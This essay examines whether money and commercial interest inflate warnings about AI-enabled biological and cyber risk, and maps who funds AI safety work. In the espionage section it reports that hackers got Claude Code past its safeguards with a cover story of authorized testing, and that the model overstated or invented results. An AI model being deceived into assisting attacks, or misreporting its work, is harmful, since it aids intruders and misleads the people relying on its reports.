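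For the November article, SecureBio worked with RAND to find out why the chatbots in the trial had not helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one task that only 12 chatbot users had completed. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had chosen the right materials, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to explain most of the failures. Notebooks and chat records showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could work, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the chatbots had caused some of the failures that others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill.

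This is a real correction, and critics can check it. It would inspire more confidence if worried groups examined frightening results as closely as reassuring ones, but nobody seems to have counted how often each kind is re-examined.

The policy claims changed less than the forecasts. Companies kept their safeguards, and biosecurity groups shifted their emphasis from what existing chatbots could do to what newer ones might do. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. However, the case for that work never depended on chatbots alone.

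Moving on to newer models is reasonable if they are better, but it can also keep a claim from ever being proved wrong. One safeguard is to say beforehand what result would change your mind, as Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do. If a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.7%. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected only 7% of chatbot users to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

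### What a 2025 result says about 2026 models

Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than any the participants used. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. This makes greater uplift plausible, but it does not show that beginners would now succeed, because they might still mishandle good advice.

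Written tests already show large gains. In one 2026 experiment, beginners with chatbots answered biology problems about four times as accurately as those with only the internet, and beat experts on some sets of questions. As models improve from month to month, such scores rise and laboratory results go out of date, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 trial with current models. METR's article proposes running such trials about twice a year.

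The trial's other limits could have led it to understate or overstate the risk. Participants were still learning to use chatbots, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong, so practised users might do better. But a real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, combine the separate steps and get past safety filters that the researchers had switched off.

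Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario from the attacker's side. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference, though assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and points out that no law required the company to act. Much legitimate research could also support a weapon, so the cases do not show that anyone was building one.

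## Cybersecurity: warnings from those who sell or study protection

Criminals and spies break into computers every day, so researchers can compare warnings about hacking with a long record of real attacks. However, many victims don't disclose attacks, and companies that sell protection collect much of the evidence. Donors worried about AI have played little part in this history, so it is a better guide to commercial motives than to philanthropic ones.

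### The "cyber bomb"

Around 2010, American politicians began comparing cyberattacks to weapons of mass destruction, and Congress considered bills to regulate the security of private networks. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) called this threat inflation. They were not disinterested either, since they worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that usually opposes regulation and has received money from foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch.

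Their main complaint was that the public could not check the claims. In 2008 a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the United States was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace. Part of its evidence was that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob to see if it's locked. Any amateur can do it, and the number of attempts doesn't show how many people got in.

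They were harder on *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. Clarke and Knake imagine an attack that blows up refineries, releases chlorine gas and kills several thousand Americans, and they claim that several countries could do this in fifteen minutes. The real attacks they document were mostly floods of requests that overwhelmed websites, as in Estonia in 2007. They admit that these were primitive but suggest that Russia was saving its best weapons for a larger war, and by that reasoning a lack of serious attacks can never be reassuring.

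Clarke and Knake connected the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a computer worm, although an American and Canadian task force had found in 2004 that no malicious software contributed. They also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that three Brazilian investigations had attributed to soot and dust on power lines. The evidence against both claims was public before the book came out, so neither was an honest error in the sense used here, even if Clarke and Knake believed both.

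Brito and Watkins also saw a parallel with Iraq. In 2002 Vice President Cheney supported a claim about Iraq's nuclear programme by citing a *New York Times* story that had come from his own administration. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, on the word of anonymous intelligence officials, that foreign spies had left software in the electricity grid that could disrupt it. The head of a House subcommittee then cited the article at a hearing, and a newspaper review cited it as support for *Cyber War*, which made one anonymous claim look like several independent ones.

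Brito and Watkins thought a "cyber-industrial complex" was forming, like the "military-industrial complex" President Eisenhower had warned of. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, wrote in the *Washington Post* that power, transport and water systems were at risk. By then he was a vice president at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor. Two senators began an article with his claim that the country would lose a cyberwar. This shows that someone who stood to profit was influential, but not that profit motivated him. McConnell had spent much of his career in intelligence and may have held the same view before he joined the company.

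*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agrees that large contractors had flocked to cybersecurity for its budgets and often cared more about revenue than about solving problems. But researchers had been discussing those problems long before the contractors arrived. The reply adds that if strangers try your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. It also describes software executives who dismissed real threats because nobody could show them hard data, so secrecy can cause understatement as well as alarm.

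The reply is less convincing when it argues that an enemy could deliberately cause any failure that can happen by accident. That may be true, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is. Brito and Watkins shifted a little too. In their April 2011 working paper, they wrote that advocates of regulation lacked clear evidence of "a serious threat". In the later journal version, they call the risks "real and pressing" and object only to the lack of evidence for "doomsday threats".

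Later events supported both sides. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies to be able to disrupt them in a crisis, much as the anonymous officials had said in 2009. DomainTools' *Newsletter Number 9, Keep On Movin' Down The Line* describes Salt Typhoon, another group linked to the Chinese state, with targets in the United States, Britain, Taiwan and the European Union.

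So the threat was real, and CITP was right that contractors' profits did not disprove it. But no cyberattack has killed thousands of people, and spying, theft and extortion have done most of the harm. Brito and Watkins were also right that evidence is better when outsiders can check it. They accepted Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as a verifiable threat because anyone could examine its code. The American agencies likewise published technical details of the Chinese intrusions in 2024, which gave outsiders far more to check than the newspaper story had.

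### How one answer can add $10 billion

Estimates of the cost of cybercrime have varied enormously. In 2009 an AT&T executive told the Senate that cybercriminals' revenues were about $1 trillion, while an expert at the network equipment maker Cisco put that year's losses at $560 million. Such estimates usually come from surveys, and *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why a survey can be wildly wrong even when the people running it are honest.

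Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people in a country of 200 million how much they lost to cybercrime last year. Each person represents 200,000 people, so every dollar someone reports adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Twenty people say they were victims, and nineteen of them report losing $500 each. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how much the twentieth reports losing.

| Loss the twentieth victim reports | Estimated national loss |
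|---|---|
| $500 | $2.0 billion |
| $5,000 | $2.9 billion |
| $50,000 | $11.9 billion |

If the true loss was $5,000 and someone typed an extra zero, that error quadruples the estimate. Understated losses can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If one of the other nineteen forgot their loss, the estimate would fall by only $0.1 billion.

The US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft in 2006 and discarded two answers that did not seem to describe it. Including them would have raised its estimate of losses from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so the apparent fall in 2006 may have resulted more from discarding the two answers than from a decline in identity theft.

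Rare crimes are also hard to measure with surveys. If 1% of people were victims and another 1% falsely say they were, half of the reported cases could be invented. If victims are five times as likely as others to answer the survey, the crime will look about five times as common as it is.

Florêncio and Herley emphasize overestimates, but small surveys can also miss enormous losses. Suppose one person in 10,000 lost $1 million in a country of 200 million people, for a total of $20 billion. About nine in ten surveys of 1,000 people would include none of these victims and miss the losses. The tenth would probably include one victim and produce an estimate of $200 billion.

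The Federal Trade Commission had no security products to sell, yet its estimates varied by tens of billions of dollars. A commercial motive can still affect which estimate a company quotes, since a security company can choose the $200 billion survey and a bank can choose one of the other nine.

Readers can check a loss estimate by looking for the median, the middle value when losses are ranked by size. A 2007 survey of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords or money, found an average loss of $857 but a median of $200. A gap that wide means a few people's answers account for most of the total. Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any estimate that comes without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

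### Victims who cannot pay

On 1 October 2018, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab revealed that spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, and that they suspected the Saudi government. Abdulaziz had been using the phone to plan a campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered on 2 October. Citizen Lab found the spyware even though security companies had more money and staff.

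Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* (2020) that this was typical. Security companies publish free reports on hacking groups largely to advertise their paid services. A report about an ingenious attack on a bank attracts other banks, whereas human rights groups can rarely afford to buy those services. Of 629 company reports published between 2009 and 2018, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 (4%) were mainly about such attacks. Eight reports tracked spyware that companies sell to governments, although Citizen Lab had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

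These percentages can't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, which has its own reason to emphasize such attacks. There is better evidence about one hacking group, APT28, which works for Russian military intelligence. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 campaign were activists, journalists and other members of civil society. In a campaign that Citizen Lab studied, the share was 21%, almost as high as for governments. But of 57 company reports about APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority.

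The companies did not need to exaggerate to give this impression. Someone who read all 57 reports would learn much about real attacks on armies and governments, but might still conclude that Russian spies rarely targeted journalists. Commercial funding can therefore make some threats seem larger than they are and hide others in the same set of reports.

### The ransomware paper that MIT withdrew

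In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk, published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They examined 2,811 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless the victim pays, and wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

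The 80% figure comes from labelling eight criminal groups as users of AI and counting all their attacks, not from finding AI in 80% of attacks. The eight groups carried out 2,272 attacks, or 80.8% of the total, and a gang called LockBit accounts for 815 of them. This method would count all 815 as AI attacks even if LockBit's only use of AI had been one member asking a chatbot to improve an email.

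The labels were also doubtful. For four of the groups, including LockBit, the source given beside the count is an advisory from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mentions AI. Without those four groups, the figure falls from 81% to 20%, and that still counts every attack by the other four as AI-powered. Siegel and colleagues also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks, though neither used AI.

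The claim became stronger as it spread. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "AI-enabled" groups, but its summary said AI drove them. By September, Sivesind was telling security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. In late October, more than six months after publication, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and MIT Sloan soon took it down. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel told reporters that the paper was being revised, and that its main points were that criminals' use of AI was growing and someone should find a way to measure it. MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

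Safe Security sells AI for managing cyber risk, which the paper urged organizations to adopt, and companies pay to belong to the MIT programme that published it. These financial interests don't prove that anyone set out to mislead. But an author without a product to sell would have had less reason to accept such a generous way of counting, and MIT's name made the number look more independent than it was.

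The critics also worked in the security industry, so commercial interest doesn't push everyone in an industry the same way. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells software security, and an executive at the security company Sophos was among those who complained about unsupported claims of AI ransomware. Specialists who respond to attacks for a living said they had never seen a case of it. Their income also depends on attacks, but they deal with real incidents and would lose credibility with clients if they blamed AI for a breach caused by a stolen password.

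### Anthropic's espionage report

Two weeks after that episode, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for cyber espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers got Claude Code to help by telling it that the attacks were authorized security tests. They targeted about 30 organizations, and AI did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

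Many security experts were unimpressed. Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses the attacker used, which investigators normally release so that others can search their networks for the same intruder. Beaumont complained that the techniques were "off-the-shelf", CyberScoop reported. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. When Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun meant that Anthropic hoped for rules that would hurt its competitors, which included Meta.

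The missing evidence is a serious objection, and Brito and Watkins made the same one to *Cyber War*. Only Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If an AI performs ninety routine scans and a person makes the ten decisions that matter, the AI has done 90% of the steps but may have contributed less than that to the attack's success.

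The marketing theory is less persuasive. The report may have made Claude look powerful, but it also showed customers that spies had got past the company's safeguards with a simple cover story. According to Creative Collaboration's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Anthropic also admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have stolen passwords that did not work. A company that only wanted to sound frightening would have left that out. Unlike the MIT paper, the report described one campaign that Anthropic had watched directly, so it could be accurate even if incomplete.

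### What happened in autumn 2026

A year later there was much more evidence of AI-assisted hacking, some of it from bodies with nothing to sell. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

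According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Experts think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many. Reports can also outnumber attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file.

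These figures support the direction of Anthropic's warning. People who dismissed AI-run attacks as marketing in November 2025 would have predicted the following autumn poorly. Beaumont's point that the techniques were ordinary has also held up, because the British agency said much the same about the attacks of 2026. AI seems to have changed how many attacks people can carry out, and how cheaply, more than what an attack can do. Anthropic's misuse report for September 2026 covers dozens of numbered groups, as a catalogue entry shows, but a company's list can grow because misuse is spreading or because the company is looking harder.

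The 2026 increase does not support the MIT paper's claim, which was about attacks in 2023 and 2024. Even if 80% of ransomware attacks someday depend on AI, the figure Siegel and colleagues published in 2025 will still have been inflated, because the evidence for it did not exist at the time.

A security scare in October 2026 did less damage than many people expected, at least at first. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that criminals would use AI to attack millions of sites before their owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes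 how the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unprotected, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

The flaws behind that warning were real, and the decoys showed that attackers could use them. The absence of a disaster within five days is not enough to call the warning hype. It also made website owners act quickly, which may be why so little happened, though it is equally possible that large-scale attacks were harder to carry out than people had assumed. When people protect themselves in response to a warning, it becomes harder to tell whether the warning was right.

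OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's April announcement about the hacking ability of its Mythos model as marketing. Six months after the announcement, researchers were using OpenAI's own models to find critical flaws in software that runs most of the web. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but the ability it described was real, and its rivals' models soon had a similar one.

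## Financial records: who pays for AI risk work and what they own

Security companies have an obvious motive to warn of danger because they sell protection. AI risk nonprofits mostly have nothing to sell, so anyone looking for their financial interests has to look at their donors. Critics who have mapped this money are right that a few rich people pay for much of the field, but their totals often add together sums that should be counted separately. Some of these donors have also owned large stakes in an AI company, which would give them a reason to play down the danger.

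### What the largest funder pays for

Coefficient Giving publishes how much it commits to AI safety and biosecurity. The AI figures cover technical research, security and training new people for the field.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

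A commitment can take years to pay out. Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is due more than $70 million over two. The total committed in 2026 is therefore more than the field will have available to spend in a year.

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the growth in its spending. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, partly because coding agents have improved and AI companies' revenues have grown fast. It also expects new donors, and wants organizations to have hired and planned before they arrive. Critics could say that alarm attracts funding, which then produces more alarm, but a sensible funder might also spend more if AI was improving faster than expected.

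Approval has become quicker too. A typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so sceptical colleagues have fewer chances to object. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety after just 12 days of talks with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal.

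On the other hand, larger and longer grants could make recipients more independent. The aid groups that Cooley and Ron studied kept quiet when their contracts were short and insecure. Coefficient Giving's renewal grant to Epoch is worth more than twice what it gave Epoch over the previous four years, even though several Epoch researchers had been openly sceptical. This is only one grant, but a funder that paid purely for alarm probably would not have made it.

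Funding used to be less steady. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that donors lost interest. Still, one or two decisions by a funder could determine nearly all of Redwood's revenue for a year. Applicants feel this pressure too. Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, whose founder described "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

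### Totals that mix different kinds of money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt earlier counted more than $1 billion in funding for efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. According to Fortune (2025), the main donors she named were Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. In October 2026 she published a new map totaling $2.879 billion.

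The new total combines past spending, transfers between organizations and projections of future spending, so it can count the same dollar several times. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a grantmaker, which passes $80 million to a research group, which plans to spend all of it next year. Adding the three figures gives $260 million, although only $100 million entered the field. The total also depends heavily on what Weiss-Blatt decided to count. She left out $868.4 million, which would have brought it to about $3.75 billion.

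A total in the billions is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's own AI safety figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to about $1.5 billion. But two-thirds of that is money it expected to commit in 2026. That money cannot have paid for last year's warnings because nobody has received it, though the hope of receiving it might have influenced them.

A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives much larger numbers. According to the *New York Post*'s summary of the report, a network of "doomers" around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that quotes the *Post* article, calls this presentation deceptive, with good reason. The report itself counts only about $611 million that went to candidates, political groups that don't disclose their donors, and AI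 safety organizations. Much of the rest may have had little to do with AI, because Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given more than $4 billion to all causes by November 2025 (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*).

The Bull Moose Project's figure of $37.8 billion may also include money that has not been donated. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the same figure as an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would donate if they kept a promise to give away 80% of their wealth. If the Bull Moose Project was counting that promise, it treated future donations from people who run an AI company as money for campaigning against AI. The founders had not named any recipients.

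The estimate also changes with the company's value. In October 2026 each founder's shares were worth about $14 billion, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Eighty per cent of the seven founders' combined shares is about $78 billion, so the "pledged" sum had doubled even though no founder had promised a larger percentage.

The newsletter says Coefficient Giving has distributed about $336 million across all causes since 2011, which cannot be right if the funder committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 alone.

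### What the donors own

Some donors to AI risk research have invested in AI companies almost from the start. Campos and Schiff write that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, the leading donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

Moskovitz was one of the earliest investors in Anthropic. Coacci reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit that would reinvest the returns. The stake would have been worth billions by the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to a *New York Times* story reproduced at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The couple transferred it in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

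Moskovitz gave the shares to a charity, so he won't get richer from this stake if Anthropic does well. He may still have a reason to want it to do well, because the charity will then have more money to give to causes he may care about. The charity's name is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether its money pays for AI safety work or who decides when to sell. In his public statements, at least, Moskovitz doesn't protect the investment. As the company went public, he said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing".

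Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. His current stake in the company does not seem to appear in any filing or major news report. He is also the primary funder of SaferAI, according to the newsletter. Campos runs this nonprofit, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the scores.

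Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, but its score has fallen from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7. These low and falling scores are evidence against simple favouritism. The first-place ranking is harder to interpret because Anthropic may deserve it. Checking that would require a rater with no ties to the company to score the same firms.

These ties may soon matter more. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That figure covers all causes, so only part of it would go to AI safety. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits already preparing to expand. Stan argues that independent scrutiny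 of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

### What a falling share price could do

Suppose a foundation has a $10 billion endowment, holds 60% of it in one AI company, and gives away 5% of the total each year, or $500 million. If the company's shares fall by 20%, the foundation loses $1.2 billion, and its annual grants fall to $440 million until the shares recover.

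A fall of that size is quite possible. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had slipped closer to $1 trillion nine days later.

However, a nonprofit that depends on the foundation's grants would have little direct reason to protect the share price. Suppose it receives $5 million a year and publishes a critical report that lowers the company's share price by 1%, leaving the foundation with $3 million less to give each year. If the foundation cuts every grant by the same percentage, the nonprofit loses only $30,000. But the foundation loses a hundred times as much, and might decide not to renew the grant at all. Even without a threat, the nonprofit's staff might worry about this and soften the report.

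This is a reason to be gentle with one company, but not necessarily with AI in general. Suppose the company has sales of $30 billion, or 30% of a $100 billion market. The table compares a warning about the company's own models with a general alarm that leads to new rules and shrinks the whole market by 10%.

| Event | Size of market | Company's share | Company's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | $100 billion | 30% | $30 billion |
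| Warning about the company | $100 billion | 25% | $25 billion |
| General alarm, same market share | $90 billion | 30% | $27 billion |
| General alarm, customers prefer a careful company | $90 billion | 35% | $31.5 billion |

General alarm about AI can therefore hurt Anthropic or help it, depending on how customers react. Anthropic might gain because it presents itself as the careful AI company. But a long halt to AI development would probably hurt every company that trains AI models, even those with a reputation for care. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic would have a financial reason to prefer warnings about its rivals, or rules it could easily follow, to warnings about Anthropic or a halt. Moskovitz's call for a slowdown goes against that interest.

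### Money on the other side

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence the public, and they have far more of it than AI safety funders do. Anthropic raised over $80 billion by selling shares in November 2026, about 80 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year. Most of Anthropic's money will presumably go to building AI, so the industry isn't necessarily spending 80 times as much on persuasion. But a company with that much money can easily afford to answer a study it dislikes.

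Election spending is a closer comparison. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money directly to candidates. It launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York.

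The group and its affiliates had just over $20 million left. That amount plus what it had spent is far less than $100 million, so the launch figure probably included pledges that donors had not yet paid. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. Including the full $100 million in a tally of industry money would be the same mistake as counting pledges to AI safety as money received.

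Safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the same elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. The $48 million total exceeds the $28.4 million spent by Leading the Future and its affiliates, which suggests that the safety side outspent its opponents. But the smaller figure leaves out other industry spending, which could reverse the result.

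The two sides also overlap. Anthropic backs Public First, a pro-safety group that gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws. Researchers at OpenAI have also given to the safety side, while their company's president was funding the other side.

Some donors gave to the safety side in response to the industry's money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism in New York, told Curi that he began giving after seeing how much Leading the Future was raising. He feared that politicians would be too frightened of the group to speak freely. Each side's spending gives the other a reason to spend more, whether or not voters end up better informed.

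### Ten thousand hostile posts

The attacks on safety groups in September 2026 may have had rich supporters of their own. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) analyses more than 10,000 posts on X, found through keyword searches with the help of AI tools. Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies, identified dozens of accounts that were spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability laws make new rules unnecessary.

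Every kind of attack became much more common after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Johnston concludes that overlapping accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and their political operatives produced or amplified much of the backlash. Some of the accounts belonged to people linked to Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, another political group with ties to the industry. But Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

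Johnston argues for the safety side, but readers can check the accounts he names. A more serious weakness is that he chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so his sample can show that people with industry ties took part but not how common such ties are among sceptics in general. Critics acting separately would also produce a burst of posts after a widely discussed resignation. Parker Thayer's claim that a funded network had promoted Coxon's posts has the same problem. Payments for posts, or instructions about what to write, would be much better evidence of either campaign.

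Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. The main lesson of his analysis is that if funding were enough to discredit an argument, it would also discredit much of the case against the safety groups.

### When everyone is connected

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of twelve organizations, published a letter about embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The forum said companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) responded by mapping the network of ties between billionaires, AI companies, charities and the evaluators.

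Bak-Coleman's network shows billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help set up evaluators. It also shows staff moving among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, a university centre funded by effective altruists, and Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds AI safety work. Bak-Coleman says the network is incomplete and that he relied heavily on AI to draw it, and he asks readers to report errors.

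Senior figures in the field have similar ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this had influenced any grants. Joseph Carlsmith, whose report on AI risk drew such varied estimates from its reviewers, moved from the same funder to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says he showed his account of the move to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it.

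Bak-Coleman and Weiss-Blatt document many of the same ties but worry about different problems. Weiss-Blatt thinks donors pay for excessive alarm. Bak-Coleman also calls predictions of human extinction "crank claims", but his main concern here is that evaluators may be too close to the companies to hold them to account. Both could be right, even about the same group, but we can't tell from these ties alone whether either is.

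Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if BP and Shell replaced the AI companies in this network. Few people would trust the inspectors, and he is right that selling some shares might not restore that trust. Under its own conflict-of-interest policy, METR also considers whether a reasonable outsider would trust its work less. But the oil comparison is a poor guide to which way the evaluators are biased, because oil investors seldom demand that the companies slow down.

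Ties are also easy to find in a small field. Suppose 30% of experienced AI safety researchers have worked for an AI company or one of the major funders, and an evaluator hires ten of them without considering their past employers. The chance that none has such a tie is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A map of these ties would therefore connect about 97% of such evaluators to the companies or funders, even if nobody had tried to place a friend there. To learn more, we would need to know how large each tie is, whether it still exists and whether the evaluator could lose anything because of it.

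Maps of money and jobs can show who is exposed to pressure, but they cannot show that anyone changed a conclusion because of it. For example, Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". But Adler and Hedley both used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so someone looking for a motive could attribute the remark to that tie instead. If ties can explain both praise and criticism, they explain very little unless we also know what similar experts without them would say.

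## Surveys and forecasts: whether funded experts see more danger and are right

Nobody seems to have run the simplest test of whether donors' money makes experts exaggerate, which would be to ask the same question of experts who receive it and equally qualified experts who don't. But several groups with different sources of income have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, and some people also made shorter-term predictions about AI that we can now compare with what happened.

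### How worried each group is

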